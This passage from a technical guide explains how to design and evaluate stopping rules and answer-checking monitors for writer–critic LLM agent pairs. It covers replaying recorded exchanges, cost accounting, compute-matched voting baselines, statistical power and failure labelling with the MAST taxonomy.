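finish           if no check has failed the current answer, and similar
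                 recorded exchanges were accurate enough:
                     return it, marked "unchecked"
                 otherwise: hand over to a person
```

The cap comes first so that a mistake in a later check can't keep the exchange running, and so that the reserve for the external check remains available. The role check comes before anything that relies on the agents' fields, because an endorsement means little if the critic has started writing the draft. The requirements check comes before the loop check, which compares answers and needs them in the required form. The loop check comes before the change check so that the log records a return to an old answer as a return, not as a new idea. The external check usually uses the most resources, so it runs only on answers that the earlier checks haven't ruled out.

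Only the external check can approve an answer outright, so the designer should reserve "pass" for a decisive test, such as recalculating the filling time from the numbers in the task. The designer should record success on a partial test as "unknown".

### An illustrative exchange

The exchange below is invented. A writer and a critic work on the tank problem with a cap of six rounds, and the external check is a unit converter with a calculator. The harness logs the monitor's decisions but doesn't carry them out, so the exchange runs to the end. The monitor makes each decision as if it hadn't intervened before.

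| Round | What the agents do | Answer | What the checks find | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The writer takes 3 cubic metres as 300 litres; the critic asks for the division | 7.5 | No fault, but no endorsement yet | Continue |
| 2 | The writer adds 300 ÷ 40 = 7.5; the critic endorses it | 7.5 | Agreed; the converter gives 3,000 litres, not 300 | Intervene: name the false claim |
| 3 | Both confirm the answer in new words | 7.5 | Stalled; the same claim fails | Intervene: name the false claim |
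| 4 | The critic rewrites the draft | 7.5 | Role slip | Intervene: ask for the turn again |
| 5 | The writer allows for a slow start; the critic asks why | 8 | Changed on a claim from memory; the volume still fails | Intervene: name the false claim |
| 6 | The critic endorses the new answer | 8 | Cap reached; the volume still fails | Hand over |

By round 2, only the converter shows that anything is wrong. The agents have kept to their roles, the division is correct, the answer is in minutes and both agents endorse it.

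### Recording once, replaying every rule

A designer can compare stopping rules fairly by recording each exchange once, up to the cap, and running every rule on the same messages, as Shrivastava did. During a replay, the program feeds each rule one round at a time and records the round at which the rule stops.

Replaying the invented exchange gives these results:

| Rule | Stops after round | Returns |
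|---|---|---|
| Stop when both agents endorse the answer | 2 | 7.5 |
| Stop after a round with nothing new | 3 | 7.5 |
| Always three rounds | 3 | 7.5 |
| Always six rounds | 6 | 8 |
| Combined monitor | Intervenes after 2 | Unknown |

The live monitor and the replay should call the same function. In an earlier version of Shrivastava's project, two pieces of code applied the stopping conditions in different orders, so the reason reported for a stop could differ from the real one. A more serious fault was that the writer never received the source passages, although the judge scored its drafts on how well those passages supported them. Logging the exact prompts makes such a mistake easy to find.

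*Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) compared cutoffs on recorded debates. Its short fixed cutoff had the highest average accuracy and used the fewest tokens. Rules that based the cutoff on the agents' answers helped on some tasks but used more tokens. Accuracy after round 3 was not clearly different from accuracy after rounds 2, 4 or 5.

A record can't show what happens after its last round, but it can support a rough projection. The designer counts how often a round repairs a wrong answer (*r*) and how often it spoils a right one (*h*). Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves that if both rates stay constant and add up to no more than 1, accuracy moves steadily towards

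*r* / (*r* + *h*)

With *r* = 10% and *h* = 2%, that limit is 83%. More rounds would therefore raise the accuracy of agents that start at 70% and lower it for agents that start at 90%. In practice, most changes come in the first exchange, so the designer should estimate *r* and *h* from later rounds before using them to judge whether a higher cap would help.

### The cost of running a rule and the cost of testing it

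Shrivastava separates operational tokens, which a rule uses when it runs, from evaluation tokens, which the researcher uses to measure the result. If a judge scores every final answer so that the designer can compare two rules, the tokens it uses should count as evaluation tokens. But if a rule calls the judge after every round to decide whether to stop, as Shrivastava's full rule does, the tokens used in those calls are operational.

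Reusing stored verdicts can hide that cost. To save money, Shrivastava had the judge score each distinct draft once and reused the score whenever another rule needed it. The replay must still include in each rule's cost every verdict the rule would have required in live use.

Tokens are only part of the bill. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends logging six quantities separately:

- tokens spent on hidden reasoning;
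- all tokens read and written, including repeated instructions and history;
- money;
- elapsed time;
- the number of independent answers;
- calls to outside tools and checkers.

These don't combine into a single score, so the designer should decide which ones matter before looking at the accuracy results.

### Testing interventions

Replaying a recorded exchange can't show how the agents would respond to an intervention, because the recorded agents never received it. In the invented exchange, replay shows that the monitor would have named the false claim after round 2, but not whether the writer would have corrected it. Replay also can't show the effect of changing a prompt or replacing an agent.

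To test an intervention, the harness has to return to the state saved just before it and generate new messages from there. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) used this method to find which errors in agent runs cause later ones. A model rewrote the faulty step, the agent continued from the repaired version, and a judge looked for the later error. The researchers reused all tool results from the original run so that only the agent's reasoning could change.

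Their estimate overstates the effect. They used only runs in which the later error had originally occurred, then counted how often it was missing from the new continuation. Because sampling is random, some of those errors would also have disappeared if the agent had continued again from the unrepaired step. The harness should therefore generate several continuations with the intervention and several without it, and compare the two groups.

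Keeping the old tool results can also mislead. If the intervention makes the writer send 3,000 litres to the calculator instead of 300, the stored result of 7.5 belongs to a different calculation. The test can rerun tools that only compute or look things up, but it needs a copy of the original state to rerun tools that change files or accounts.

An intervention test should also include exchanges in which the monitor raised a false alarm. Otherwise, it counts only the wrong answers that the intervention corrects and misses the right answers that it makes wrong.

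### Baselines at equal cost

A pair has to do better than simpler uses of the same resources. The simplest is a single answer from the stronger model, tested both with its usual prompt and with more room to reason. In *The Cost of Consensus*, one Qwen agent that was told to work carefully and verify its answer reached 66.7% on hard exam questions with 619 tokens, while debate reached 60.7% with 17,401 tokens. The longer prompt doesn't always help. It lowered Ministral's accuracy on hard arithmetic from 24.7% to 18.7%.

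A vote among independent answers is the more demanding baseline. The number of answers it should include depends on which token count the designer holds equal between the two methods. In the earlier example, with 600 tokens of instructions per prompt and 500 per message, the two agents together read 11,100 tokens and write 3,000 over three rounds. An agent producing one independent answer reads 600 and writes 500.

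| Cost held equal | Exchange | One answer | Answers for the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 3,000 | 500 | 6 |
| Price, if writing costs five times as much as reading | 26,100 | 3,100 | 8.4 |
| All tokens | 14,100 | 1,100 | 12.8 |

The last figure follows from a general formula. If *n* is the number of turns and *r* is now the message's share of the cost of one answer, here 500/1,100, the exchange costs as much as

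*n* + *r* × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

independent answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives a similar formula for debates in which all agents reply at once.

*PACE* also gives a rule for interpreting comparisons in which the exchange and the baseline use different amounts of compute. If a baseline is at least as accurate as the exchange and uses no more compute, the exchange adds nothing. To credit the exchange with a gain, the designer must show that it beats a baseline that uses at least as much compute. In the example, a vote of six that matches the pair's accuracy is enough to show that the exchange adds nothing. If the pair beats the vote of six, the designer still has to compare it with a vote of 13.

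Many published gains don't hold up under this test. In an audit of nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 cases where a multi-agent system beat a single answer and the study also reported a repeated-sampling baseline. In 53 of those cases, the system did not beat that baseline. On average, the multi-agent systems were 4.2 points less accurate than sampled or budget-matched baselines.

Even a fairly strict study can give debate an advantage. Ferreira and colleagues allowed debate and voting nine answers each and found debate no better, although it used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents kept rereading each other's messages. For teams of different models, the vote drew on the same models in the same proportions as the debate, and debate scored 88.4% to the vote's 89.4%. A designer testing a mixed pair should build the vote in the same way.

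Other studies report better results for debate. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports a gain of 1.3 points over voting at comparable compute. But debate was the more efficient method when it had more agents than rounds, and a pair meets that condition only if it stops after one round. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), debate beat a single agent with a long chain of reasoning when both wrote the same number of tokens, but voting did at least as well as debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate had a slight lead on average, with many wins and losses that nearly cancelled out. This evidence suggests that voting will be hard to beat on questions with short answers, and that the exchange is worth building only if a test on the actual task shows a gain.

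A vote doesn't work for essays or reports, because no two drafts are the same. The fair comparison for these is to generate several drafts independently and have one further call read them all and write the final version, using the same total compute as the exchange.

A placebo is also useful when the agents hold different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested debates in which each agent saw only part of the evidence. The debates did better than a pool of independent answers that used less compute, but worse than a placebo with mismatched message content, and worse than guessing among the four options. The first comparison alone would have suggested that the agents were pooling what they knew.

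### Why small tests mislead

If two methods are both right with probability *p* on separate sets of *n* questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At 95% accuracy and 200 questions per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is about 2.2 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.4 points on each side of the measured difference. Morandi gives this figure as a reason not to rank the methods in the sequential-test study. Narrowing the interval to one point on each side would take about 3,800 questions per method.

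Giving both methods the same questions usually helps, because questions that both get right or both get wrong drop out of the comparison. But at high accuracy few questions remain. In Morandi's maths test, the vote got 198 of 200 questions right and the sequential test 194. Even if the vote got right every question that the sequential test did, plus four more, chance would produce a 4–0 split in one direction or the other one time in eight. A split with no wins on one side has to reach 6–0, a gap of three percentage points, before chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. Harder questions are therefore better for comparing methods, as long as they resemble the real task.

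The same caution applies if the monitor makes no errors in testing. If all 100 test answers it approves are right, its true error rate could still be 3%, since a monitor with that rate would get a perfect score about 5% of the time.

### Labelling what went wrong

Accuracy shows how often a pair fails but not why, so someone has to read some of the failed exchanges. Readers who use the same list of failure types can compare their findings. Cemri et al. (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built the best-known list, MAST, from recorded runs on coding, mathematics and general tasks. It sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of the result.

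To test the labels, three annotators independently applied them to 15 runs and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two annotators would agree on half the labels by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed on 94%. Cemri et al. then had a language model label more runs and report that it agreed closely with people. Repeated steps made up 15.7% of the labelled failures, and not recognising when to stop made up 12.4%. These are shares of failures, not of runs, so they don't measure how often a pair will loop. The runs also used old models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.

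Some models label faults much better than others. When Hou, Pitre and colleagues had other models assign the MAST labels, Mistral Small 3.1 reached an F1 score of 38% and Gemma 3 only 14%. Gemma was right about whether a fault was present 69% of the time, yet it found fewer than 6% of the actual faults. Most faults are absent from most runs, so a judge that rarely reports any can look accurate. Before using a model to label hundreds of exchanges, the designer should label a few dozen by hand and check how many of those faults the model finds.

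The list also has gaps. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared it with failures of such systems reported on GitHub and found that 63% were of types with no counterpart in MAST. But MAST is a reasonable starting point for a pair because it draws finer distinctions about coordination between agents. A designer can add a label for problems in the harness, such as a transcript that overflows the context window.

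### Setting thresholds and measuring them again

The designer should choose thresholds on one set of questions and report results on another. Shrivastava assigned each question to a set by a fixed calculation on its identifier, which prevented hand-picking favourable questions. The distance rule scored 0.661 on the 20 tuning questions, compared with 0.629 for the three-round cap, but the cap was slightly ahead on the 60 test questions. If the designer adjusts a threshold after seeing the test results, those questions become tuning data and the next test requires new ones.

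Not every change to the system requires new exchanges:

| What changed | What the designer can keep | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold or the order of checks | The full record | The replay |
| The embedding model | The messages | Distances and their thresholds |
| The judge's model or prompt | The messages | Verdicts, error rates and the rules that use them |
| An agent's model, role or prompt | The questions and their answers | The exchanges, then every measurement based on them |

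Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the harness should also check for shifts in live use. Morandi suggests recalibrating when the share of exchanges that reach consensus moves by more than five percentage points, and reviewing 1% of those that hit the cap. The batches must be large enough that chance rarely causes a shift of that size. If a pair normally agrees on 75% of questions, chance alone moves the rate by at least five points in about one in ten batches of 200 questions, but hardly ever in a batch of 1,000.

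The consensus rate can also stay at 75% while more of the agreed answers are wrong. The designer should therefore keep a fixed set of questions with known answers, run the pair on it at regular intervals and after every known update, and compare the results question by question with the previous run.
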